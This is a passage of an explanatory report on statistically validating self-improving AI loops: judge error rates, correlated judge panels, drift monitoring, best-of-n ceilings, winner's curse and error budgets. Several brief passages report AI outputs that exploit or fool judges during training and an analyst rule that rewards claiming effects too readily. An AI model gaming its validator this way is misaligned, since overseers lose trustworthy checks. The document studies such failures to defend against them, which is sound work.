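3. The validator sees only the attempt, and training makes its output more like the better-informed copy's.
4. A further reward for correct verdicts improves its accuracy.

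The trained validator no longer needs the reference solution. When it accepted the same share of solutions as the untrained one, its precision was roughly three to five times as high. On difficult mathematics problems, accuracy after the last round was 20.6% with the untrained validator and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest science questions, which the model had never solved in a preliminary test, accuracy was 2.1% with the untrained validator and 21.0% with the trained one. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly.

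The method needs reference solutions during training, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended writing. It also trains the validator on the current model's mistakes. Wu and Raghunathan expect a better model to produce harder cases for the next round of validator training, so the error rates need measuring again after each round.

### Why a panel of judges is worth fewer votes than it has

Another common remedy is to let several models vote, which helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people on each of 1,000 items.

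The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula given earlier for repeated runs gives an effective number of votes of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

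Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The average correlation was only slightly lower between families than within them, and the most highly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is consistent with the finding that models judge other families' answers better than their own. A validator from another family may avoid a bias towards its own answers and still make many of the same mistakes as the other judges on a panel.

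Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a test of preferences with clear right answers. If the same correlation applied to the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference, that panel would have about 1.7 effective votes.

Shared errors also make drift harder to detect, because outputs that exploit one judge may fool the judge used to check it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against a reasoning judge produced outputs that also fooled the stronger reference judge.

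### How to monitor drift

An evaluator can look for drift with a fixed labelled set, fresh samples of current outputs, and planted faults. Each can reveal changes that the others miss.

**A fixed labelled set** shows whether the validator itself has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge repeatedly re-score items that people labelled before monitoring began. Since the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift its average disagreement with the labels.

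Testing for a shift after every new score, at the usual 5% level, causes many false alarms because each test is another chance to be wrong. In Li's experiments, this common procedure raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a test that works like a bet against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and each new score multiplies the stake by some factor. If the judge is unchanged, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks. Li's actual threshold is higher, to allow for several such bets at once. The test correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs that replaced it with a different model version, and in 110 of 120 runs that gave it a stricter prompt.

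No such test is needed when the validator is known to have changed. Wang and Qi treat a validator as unmeasured as soon as its model or settings change. A fixed set of items can't show that the system being judged has started making subtler mistakes, because the items stay the same.

Labeling fresh samples can reveal whether the error rates have changed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people label about 300 current outputs each week. The sample includes outputs that the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on newer items. If the judge has drifted, the team adjusts it, reviews the new version by hand and keeps the old one in case it needs to revert.

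Sampling candidates by verdict lets the evaluator estimate precision, but the sample may include too few good rejected candidates to estimate the FRR. Suppose people label 150 candidates that validator B accepted and 150 that it rejected. The accepted candidates give B's precision to within about 8 points. But only 50 of B's 9,075 rejected candidates are good, so a sample of 150 will contain 0.8 good ones on average, far too few to measure the FRR. To calculate the FAR, the evaluator also has to weight the two groups by their true sizes, because B rejects almost ten times as many candidates as it accepts.

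During training, a stronger judge can check the outputs more often than people can. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) re-grades the model's answers every 20 steps with a judge from another model family. A fixed bias could explain a constant gap between the two judges' scores, but it cannot explain the training judge's score rising while the other judge's score falls.

The samples also need to cover conditions that the loop has not used. In a driving experiment, Huang and colleagues found that some versions improved on the loop's own data but got worse in another city. A judge that made no errors on the loop's data would have kept 8 of 15 such versions. They therefore recommend a judge whose test cases are hidden from the system, and they let that judge decide which versions to keep.

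**Planted faults** work as described in the section on measuring error rates, except that the evaluator adds them to current outputs known to be good. They also expose a validator that always gives the same score, such as the platform judge described earlier. The results apply only to the kinds of fault planted, so the set should include mistakes found in recent fresh samples, such as an answer that meets only one of two requirements. Random faults cannot replace adversarial testing, because people can deliberately craft outputs that mislead model judges.

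## What do errors do when the validator picks the best of many candidates?

During training, a false accept is only one of thousands of small influences on the model. But when a system writes many candidates and submits only one, a single false accept can become the final result. This is why, in Hou's work, flipping 10% of the validator's verdicts did little harm in training but lost 43% of the possible improvement when the validator picked the best of 32 answers.

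### The ceiling on selection

Suppose a system writes n candidates for one task, and the loop submits one of the accepted candidates at random. As before, θ is the chance that a candidate is good and p is the chance that the validator accepts it. If the validator's errors are random and independent, the chance that a submitted candidate is good is simply the validator's precision:

(1 − FRR)θ / p, where p = (1 − FRR)θ + FAR(1 − θ)

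This does not depend on n. Writing more candidates only raises the chance that the validator accepts at least one of them, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, multiplies the two parts to get the overall chance of success:

chance of submitting a good candidate = [(1 − FRR)θ / p] × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With validator B and θ = 5%, precision is 4.5% / 9.25% = 48.6%, and sampling more candidates cannot raise the success rate above that. For the stricter validator A, the limit is 67.8%.

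| Candidates | At least one is good | B submits a good one | A submits a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 26.3% | 14.4% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 48.6% | 64.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 48.6% | 67.8% |

B does better with few candidates, but A overtakes it at 41 candidates. A false reject does little harm when the system can write another good candidate, whereas a false accept may end the search. How strict the validator should be therefore depends on how many candidates the loop can generate.

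Iyengar found this pattern in an agent that repairs real software. The validator was a language model that estimated the probability that each repair was right. When the agent had only one attempt, submitting the repair only if the estimate was at least 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the validator rejected good repairs and the agent couldn't try again. The best plan used no validator when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter threshold when it had four or more.

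### Where the argument came from

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made the ceiling argument for coding models. It used the original tests for *MBPP* and a similar collection, *HumanEval*, as the validator and much larger sets of tests as the reference. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts, although many researchers at the time hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests.

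Stroebl and colleagues gave each good submission one point and subtracted a penalty for each bad one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even though the attempts themselves cost nothing. If the penalty is high enough, the best choice is not to attempt the task at all.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false accepts, while Iyengar found that the FAR on *HumanEval* rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The findings are compatible because the first counts false accepts as a share of accepted programs, while the FAR counts them as a share of wrong programs. A strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch and still make up less of what the tests accept, because it makes far fewer of them. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model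 is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 3.3% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, 11.9% of the accepted programs are wrong.

Drawing more samples does not remove false accepts in mathematics either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found a gap between them at every number of samples tried.

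### When tasks differ in difficulty

The formula applies to one task at a time, so Iyengar calculates the chance of success for each task and averages the results. This usually gives a lower ceiling than putting the average θ into the formula.

Suppose θ is 10% for half the tasks and 0% for the other half, so the average is still 5%. With validator B, the ceiling is 66.7% for the first half and 0% for the second, or 33.3% on average. An audit that pooled all accepted candidates would still measure a precision of 48.6%, because most of them come from the easier tasks. Pooled precision can therefore overstate what the loop will achieve with many attempts per task.

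The same example shows why the share of bad submissions rises with the number of attempts, as Stroebl and colleagues observed. The share is 51.4% with one attempt per task and reaches 66.7% with unlimited attempts, because the system eventually submits something for every task, including the impossible ones.

Real tasks vary this much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 math problems at an average rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The rates measured on each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

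The validator's error rates can also vary with question difficulty. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Iyengar predicted how much the success rate would improve if the majority of nine judge verdicts replaced a single verdict. With 64 candidates, the predicted gain was 10.0 points using the same error rates for every question and 4.6 points using each question's own rates. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

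All these calculations assume that the candidates for a task are independent. If many of them are near-copies of the same wrong answer, the system has fewer than n independent chances.

### Choosing the highest score

Many validators score the candidates, and the loop submits the one with the highest score. Such a validator has no single FAR or FRR, because each threshold has its own pair. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the FAR at each threshold on the horizontal axis and the share of good candidates accepted, 1 − FRR, on the vertical axis. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left, near zero FAR, and the most lenient are at the top right.

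With many candidates, the winner nearly always has an extremely high score, so only the bottom-left end of the curve matters. Suppose validators C and D each give candidates a low, middle or high score. Both give 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones at least a middle score, so at that threshold they have exactly B's error rates. Both give 0.1% of bad candidates a high score. But C gives 10% of good candidates a high score, and D only 0.5%. If θ is 5% and the loop breaks ties at random, the chance that the winner is good is:

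| Candidates | Validator C | Validator D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 27% | 26% |
| 50 | 56% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 21% |

With eight candidates, the two validators perform almost equally well. With a thousand, C does nearly three times as well as D. D also does worse with a thousand candidates than with 50, because the chance that at least one bad candidate gets a high score rises from about 5% to 61%.

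Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the general result. For a single question, accuracy depends only on θ and the ROC curve. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, the limit for many candidates is

mθ / (mθ + 1 − θ)

Selecting from a very large number of candidates multiplies the odds of picking a good one by the slope m. For C, m is 0.10/0.001 = 100, which turns odds of 1:19 into 100:19. For D, m is 0.005/0.001 = 5, which turns the same odds into 5:19. If some threshold accepts a share of the good candidates and no bad ones, the probability of picking a good one approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

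More candidates can reduce accuracy only if the curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold becomes more lenient. D's curve does, with its slope rising from 5 to about 18 after the first segment. If the curve is concave, accuracy may stop improving or eventually become perfect. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few candidates cannot predict results with many. Even if we know the accuracy exactly for every number of candidates up to some point, its limit could still be close to 0% or 100%.

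In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered school mathematics problems, and two larger models scored the answers. Accuracy was the same with either validator when there were few samples, but differed noticeably with more. Submitting the first answer that scored above a threshold did better than submitting the highest-scoring answer for the same average number of samples, although the difference disappeared with many samples. The theory predicts both results when the curve is concave.

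A validator's highest scores can be more reliable on some tasks than on others. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weak validators. Picking the candidate with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on mathematics, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than a single judge's 46% to 49%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling in another way. They treat selection as moving probability from the model's bad answers to its good ones, and limit how far the result may depart from the model's original distribution. The shortfall from the best result possible within that limit is

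c × (1 − αJ)

where c is the smallest share of probability that has to move, and α depends on θ, p and the limit. When the limit is tight, relaxing it increases the shortfall, because the ideal result improves faster than the validator can follow. In a middle range, relaxing it further can reduce the shortfall if the validator is accurate and strict enough. Beyond that, the shortfall is constant.

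On this plateau, c is 1 − θ and α is θ/p. For validator B, the shortfall is 0.95 × (1 − 0.54 × 0.85) = 51.4%, which is the gap between the 48.6% ceiling and 100%. The plateau depends on θ/p as well as J, although the paper describes only J as determining it. Validator A's J is less than half of B's, but its shortfall is only 32.2% because it accepts so few bad candidates.

The ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider a validator that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. They prove that, as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the best possible trained model produces the original model's answers filtered by the validator, so its accuracy equals the validator's precision. *Rate or Fate?* assumed that each verdict had a fresh random error, and predicted on that basis that any positive J would eventually lead to good answers.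 If the validator instead accepts a particular bad answer every time, that answer gets the same reward as a good one.

### How to raise the ceiling

One way is to improve the candidates. If θ rises from 5% to 10%, B's ceiling rises from 48.6% to 66.7% with the same validator. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) had Qwen3-8B invent practice problems related to a difficult programming problem and train on them before attempting it. With no validator on the original problem, this raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points. The method's lead over the alternatives was larger with weaker validators, but the method failed on problems that the original model almost never solved.

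Comparing candidates with each other can also help. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a validator that processes all the candidates before scoring each one, so it can use agreement between their answers and reasoning. When it picked from 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy was up to 6% higher than with strong alternatives.

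Asking more judges helps less reliably. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of bad candidates by a larger factor than that of good ones. On mathematics problems, using nine verdicts instead of one multiplied the acceptance rate of bad candidates by 1.052 and that of good ones by 1.026, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so voting reinforced those errors. On GPQA, the vote multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and that of right ones by 1.07, which explains the gain there.

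Lu and colleagues found that the gap described in the previous section, precision minus θ, predicts how much repeated sampling improves accuracy.

### Picking among whole versions

A loop may also pick among whole versions of a system. In that case, it runs each version on many tasks and keeps the one with the highest average score, so one wrong verdict matters much less.

Wang and Qi tested this with eight versions of their airline agent's prompt. Their loop wrote some, and they made others by deleting sections of the instructions. They ran each version twice on 30 training tasks and randomly flipped a known share of the reference verdicts. They then picked the version with the highest training score and measured its success on 20 separate tasks. The loss is how much less successful it was on those tasks than the version they would have picked without the flips, averaged over 400 random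 sets of flips.

| Verdicts flipped | MCC | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 6.7 |

Flipping 20% of the verdicts did so little harm because each version's score averages many verdicts. Suppose one version succeeds in 60% of its 60 runs and another in 40%. With 20% of verdicts flipped, their expected scores are 56% and 44%. The flips add random variation of about 7 points to the difference, so the better version still comes first about 95% of the time. With 50% flipped, both expected scores are 50%, so the choice is random.

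This protection works only against random errors. If the validator gives higher scores for a confident tone, as in the earlier example, running more tasks only makes the wrong choice more certain.

The rise in the loss could also be due to chance. In a straight-line fit, the loss grows by 6.5 points as the MCC falls from 1 to 0 (a slope of −0.065), but the 95% interval for the slope, −0.234 to 0.120, includes zero. Each version tended to pass or fail all four runs of a task, so 20 test tasks left its success rate uncertain by about 24 points either way. Wang and Qi estimate that confirming the trend would take about 220 test tasks.

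The similarity of the versions also limited the test. Even a useless validator picks an average version on average, so its expected loss is at most the gap between the average and the version a perfect validator would pick. That gap was only 6.9 points, and the measured loss of 6.7 was 98% of it. In a second experiment with a retail agent, the version that the reference picked on the training tasks did 0.9 points worse than average on the test tasks, so a better validator would have gained nothing. An evaluator should check that the versions differ by more than the measurement noise before concluding that a weak validator is harmless.

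Wang and Qi could not find a minimum MCC that applies generally. The loss began to rise at an MCC of 0.41 when they averaged 60 runs per version, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15.

### The winner's curse

Even a perfect validator overstates how good the chosen version is. A version's measured score is its true success rate plus some luck in which tasks came up and how the runs went. Picking the highest score favours lucky versions, so the winner will probably score lower on new tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

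Suppose eight versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 40 tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, and the highest of eight such scores averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 61% on average, an apparent gain of 11 points when nothing has improved. Using four times as many tasks would halve that gain.

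In Wang and Qi's airline experiment, the version picked with perfect verdicts scored 20 points higher on the training tasks than on the test tasks. They attribute 9 of those points to a difference between the two task sets that affected every version, and 11 to the winner's curse. Neither effect was statistically significant, and in the retail experiment the training score did not overstate performance on the test tasks.

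Hu and Tang provide clearer evidence. They ran MIPROv2, a program that searches for better instructions, on the TREC question-sorting task, and chose between the same proposed instructions using a small and a larger set of questions. The reported gain exceeded the gain on separate questions by 5.5 points with the small set and by 0.7 points with the larger one. The larger set also led to better choices, which gained 11.4 points on the separate questions instead of 5.8. With only 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and the program kept the first.

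Testing the winner on fresh tasks that played no part in the selection gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, provided the tasks are representative. This estimate corrects the reported gain but doesn't improve the choice of winner. If the loop then uses the result to choose a different version, the tasks are no longer fresh, and repeating this over many rounds makes the problem worse.

Another remedy is to promote a version only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the incumbent's score. The interval has to be wider when there are more versions. If eight equal versions each have a 95% lower bound and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound lies above the true rate is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Using 99.4% bounds reduces this to about 5%, but with 40 tasks it widens the margin from 13 points to 20, so the loop would reject most modest improvements.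 When all versions run the same number of tasks, the bounds affect whether the top version replaces the incumbent but rarely change which version ranks first.

An evaluator can also shrink each score towards the average. If the standard deviation is 3 points for true effects and 6 points for measurement errors, only 3² / (3² + 6²), or a fifth, of a version's lead over the average is likely to be real. Wang and Qi recommend combining lower bounds with fresh tasks but have not tested either remedy on their own data.

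## How do errors add up over a long series of accepted changes?

Even if a validator judges every comparison with the incumbent correctly, small losses can accumulate over a series of accepted changes.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. If each new drug only has to come within that margin of the last one approved, the drugs can become much worse than the original over many approvals. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

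In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software without a new review each time if they followed an agreed protocol. In the simulations, the validator measures sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It approves an update if one of the two improves and the other falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

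Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of such proposals. When the validator compared each update only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%, averaged over 50 runs. When an update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, sensitivity ended at 77.8% and specificity at 78.1%.

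Comparing updates only with the original version limits the total decline but allows the loop to lose later gains. In a simulation where the proposals alternately improved and worsened, this policy ended at 74.9% on both measures, compared with 79.9% for checking against all approved versions. Checking against only the latest version did best in this simulation, at 80.1%, so the damage from that policy depends on the proposals.

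### Why 5% per test is not 5% per series

Wrong verdicts add to this decline. Suppose a validator tests n useless changes, and each has an independent probability α of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

| Useless changes tested | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.125% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 11.8% |

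If validator B, which has a false-accept rate (FAR) of 5%, checks 40 useless changes, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Even validator A, with an FAR of 1%, has a 33% chance.

The last column shows the simplest remedy. The owner of the loop sets an error budget, which is the allowed probability of a wrong acceptance over the whole series, and divides it equally among the tests. A budget of 5% over 40 tests leaves 0.125% for each. The owner must know the number of tests in advance, and every test becomes much stricter.

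The 87% figure is based on the assumptions that every proposal is useless and that the test's error rate exactly equals its nominal level. A real series usually contains some good changes, which the loop can't wrongly accept, and many tests make errors less often than their nominal level allows.

### Reusing one test set

The calculation also assumes that each test uses new data. Many loops keep one fixed test set and use its results to decide what to propose next. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that a correction for the number of tests covers repeated testing and the winner's curse, but not the use of earlier test results to choose new proposals.

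A test's error rate holds only if the candidate was chosen independently of the test cases. Suppose a test set of 100 questions happens to contain unusually many about dates. Changes that help with dates score well, so the proposer makes more of them. These later changes will keep scoring well on the same 100 questions, however often the loop tests them, without being better on new ones.

Hiding the scores reduces the problem but does not remove it, because each accept-or-reject decision also reveals something about the test set. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, shows the proposer only the decision and divides the error budget among all possible histories of decisions. If each round has eight candidates and two were accepted in the first nine rounds, there are 36 × 8² = 2,304 possible histories, each leading to eight comparisons in round ten. With a total budget of 5%, REUSE allows each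 of these comparisons an error probability of about two in a billion. To be accepted, a new version then has to fix about 30 test cases without breaking any, compared with five for an ordinary test at the 5% level.

In the experiment, a small language model repeatedly revised a program that predicts forest type from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round, and used the same 2,000 test cases throughout. The researchers measured the true effect of each accepted change on 50,000 separate cases.

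| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | Wrong acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if above the incumbent's | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide 5% equally among 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE avoided wrong acceptances without losing the gain, whereas dividing the error budget equally lost two-thirds of it. One likely reason is that REUSE uses more of its budget early, allowing each comparison in the first round 50 times as much error as equal division does. With 10,000 test cases, the two methods gained nearly the same amount, 7.19 and 6.90 points.

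The equal division ignores adaptation and also made no wrong acceptances, so the experiment does not show that adaptation did much harm by itself. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reused benchmarks have often caused less overfitting in practice than the worst-case theory predicts. The 75 wrong acceptances did little lasting damage, since the loop that made them gained as much as REUSE.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

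If a loop can obtain new test data for every change, it can use a simpler method. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, named their method after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test:

1. Propose. The system suggests changes and may screen them on development data.
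2. Freeze. The loop fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the type of test, so that nothing can change once results arrive.
3. Reserve. It sets aside part of the error budget for this test. That part is spent even if the candidate fails or the test crashes.
4. Test. It draws fresh cases and runs both versions on each one.
5. Adopt or keep. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved amount.

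Let δ be the total budget and αₖ the part reserved for test k. One possible schedule is αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]. The parts never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the fortieth 0.003%.

The theorem says that the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ, provided two conditions hold:

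- Whatever happened earlier, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes test k with probability at most αₖ.
- The amounts αₖ add up to at most δ.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let Eₖ be the event that candidate k is not an improvement but passes. By the first condition, P(Eₖ) ≤ αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. Therefore

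P(E₁ or E₂ or …) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The tests don't have to be independent, and the system may use earlier results to design later candidates. But the fresh cases must be representative, and no change may alter the validator, its data or the record of the budget. Because every accepted change must improve the same score, the guarantee also rules out bio-creep in that score, except with probability δ. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress, because a validator that rejects everything also satisfies it.

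### What the budget achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that computes integrals numerically. Each change altered how finely the program divides the interval, and performance was the share of 36 problems solved within a set tolerance. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds for each rule.

| Rule | Series with any wrong acceptance | Final performance | Comparisons per series |
|---|---|---|---|
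| Accept if better on 8 sampled problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also test each change at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also test with an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The method eliminated the observed wrong acceptances and raised final performance by nearly 2 points, but it used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing every change at the 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons, so the benefit came from collecting more evidence, not from the budget. The loosest rule still achieved most of the possible gain, although every one of its series with a wrong acceptance included at least one harmful change. With a stricter tolerance for the integrals, the loosest rule made no errors, and the budgeted tests used three times as many comparisons to reach the same result.

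Wu and colleagues also simulated abstract changes known to be helpful, neutral or harmful. Testing each change at the 5% level led to a wrong acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of series, and the error budget reduced this to 0.15% to 0.2%. The rate without a budget was far below 87% because only about 12 of the 40 proposals in a series had no effect, the preliminary screening removed most of those, and the test was conservative.

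Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were changes with no effect, because even without a budget, at most one series in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. The budget also made the loop accept fewer useful changes. When the larger improvements were worth 0.25 on the simulation's scale, the loop accepted 5.0 useful changes per series with the budget and 5.4 without it. When they were worth 0.10, it accepted 0.3 with the budget and 1.3 without it, and its total gain with the budget was about a quarter as large.

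The method has also been tried on a real model, but only briefly. The loop trained an image classifier further at three learning rates and tested the best result on 25,000 randomly drawn images. In the first round, only the new version classified 3,941 of the images correctly and only the old one classified 954 correctly, so the loop adopted the new version. On separate images, its accuracy was 77.4%, up from 65.4%. The second candidate scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the current version in development. In the test, however, only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the current version was right on 405, so the loop kept the current version. An ordinary test at the 5% significance level would have led to the same two decisions.

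### Why later improvements become harder to accept

As the budget shrinks, each test has to be stricter. A test's power is its probability of accepting a real improvement, or 1 minus its false-reject rate (FRR). Wu and colleagues calculated the power for an improvement of 0.10, with scores of +1 or −1 and at most 512 comparisons.

| Test | Error allowed | Power of their test | Highest power possible |
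|---|---|---|---|
| Any test without a budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

By the tenth test, even the best possible method would miss 85% of such improvements. The budget only partly explains the low power in the third column, because the paper's test also often misses small effects.

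More data can restore the power. For a simple test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of comparisons is enough to accept an improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

For an improvement of 0.10 and a power of 80%, this gives about 1,800 comparisons at the 5% level, 3,300 for the tenth test, 4,000 for the fortieth and 5,800 for the thousandth. Slowly increasing the number of comparisons per test therefore lets a loop keep accepting improvements of the same size. Wu and colleagues prove that if the number of comparisons has a fixed limit, as in the simulation, the loop will eventually stop accepting changes.

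Feng and colleagues avoid this standstill by limiting the expected number of wrong approvals only within a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds. This frees up the budget spent on older tests, but the guarantee no longer covers the whole life of the system. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### An AI analyst that keeps changing

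Fresh data are easy to get when a program can simulate them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses simulated data to validate AI analysts, which are systems that carry out statistical tests. The validator checks whether the analyst's own error rate, meaning how often it claims an effect when none exists, is at most 5%.

Continual validation freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated data that contain no real effect. The simulations cover many scenarios, such as different sample sizes and dropout rates. The validator accepts the version only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The probability of ever accepting a version whose true error rate exceeds that limit is at most 0.5%. This 0.5% is divided among the updates, with each update getting a smaller share than the last.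 The limit is set below 5% to leave room for this risk.

The researchers tried it on two analysts. One decides whether a drug delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product, and the other decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. They did 20 runs for each rule. Each run had ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update per round.

| Rule | Highest error rate, drug analyst | Highest error rate, shopping analyst |
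|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 9.8% | 18.3% |
| Accept if the analyst detects more real effects | 9.8% | 81.7% |
| Continual validation | 4.5% | 4.4% |

In the shopping example, accepting only apparent improvements was worse than accepting everything. An analyst can detect more real effects by claiming effects more readily, and that rule rewards doing so.

A validator that reused a fixed set of simulated studies accepted a version with an error rate above 5% in four of the 20 drug runs, because the errors occurred in scenarios that the set did not cover. In the shopping example, it accepted no such version and achieved 98% of the power of an ideal validator that knew each version's true error rate. Continual validation achieved 96% of the ideal validator's power in the shopping example and 82% in the drug example.

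Continual validation also rejected some acceptable updates. Of the 30 updates it rejected in the shopping example, 28 had true error rates above the limit, but the other two had rates of 4.35% and 4.34%. These figures aren't enough to calculate the validator's FRR, which also requires the total number of acceptable updates. The two rejections are unsurprising, because the upper bound has to fall below 4.52% and the true rates were already close to that. The paper's formula guarantees that an update with a rate of 4.35% will probably pass, but only when the validator simulates at least 800,000 datasets per scenario, compared with about 24,000 for a rate of 3.5%.

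The developer model proposed checking the shopping data every day, which would have raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the model proposed a better rule that allowed an early launch only when the evidence was very strong.

The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In 24 of 690 other scenarios for the drug analyst, the error rate exceeded 5%, reaching 5.8% when patients' responses affected who dropped out. Both analysts also used fixed code to make decisions, so the researchers could simulate many studies without calling a language model each time.

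### What two later frameworks assume

Two frameworks apply similar ideas to the software and instructions around a language model, often called its harness. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds directly on Statistical Gödel Machines. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives separate conditions for failed and successful tasks. Other papers call the framework in this second paper Safe Harness.

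| | Statistical Gödel Machines | Anytime-valid certificates | Safe Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | fresh for each test | both versions run on the same batch of tasks | fresh reference data after each accepted change |
| Tasks in use | stay the same | may shift because of the change, by a limited amount | stay the same, or shift by a known amount |
| Length of series | unlimited | unlimited | fixed in advance |
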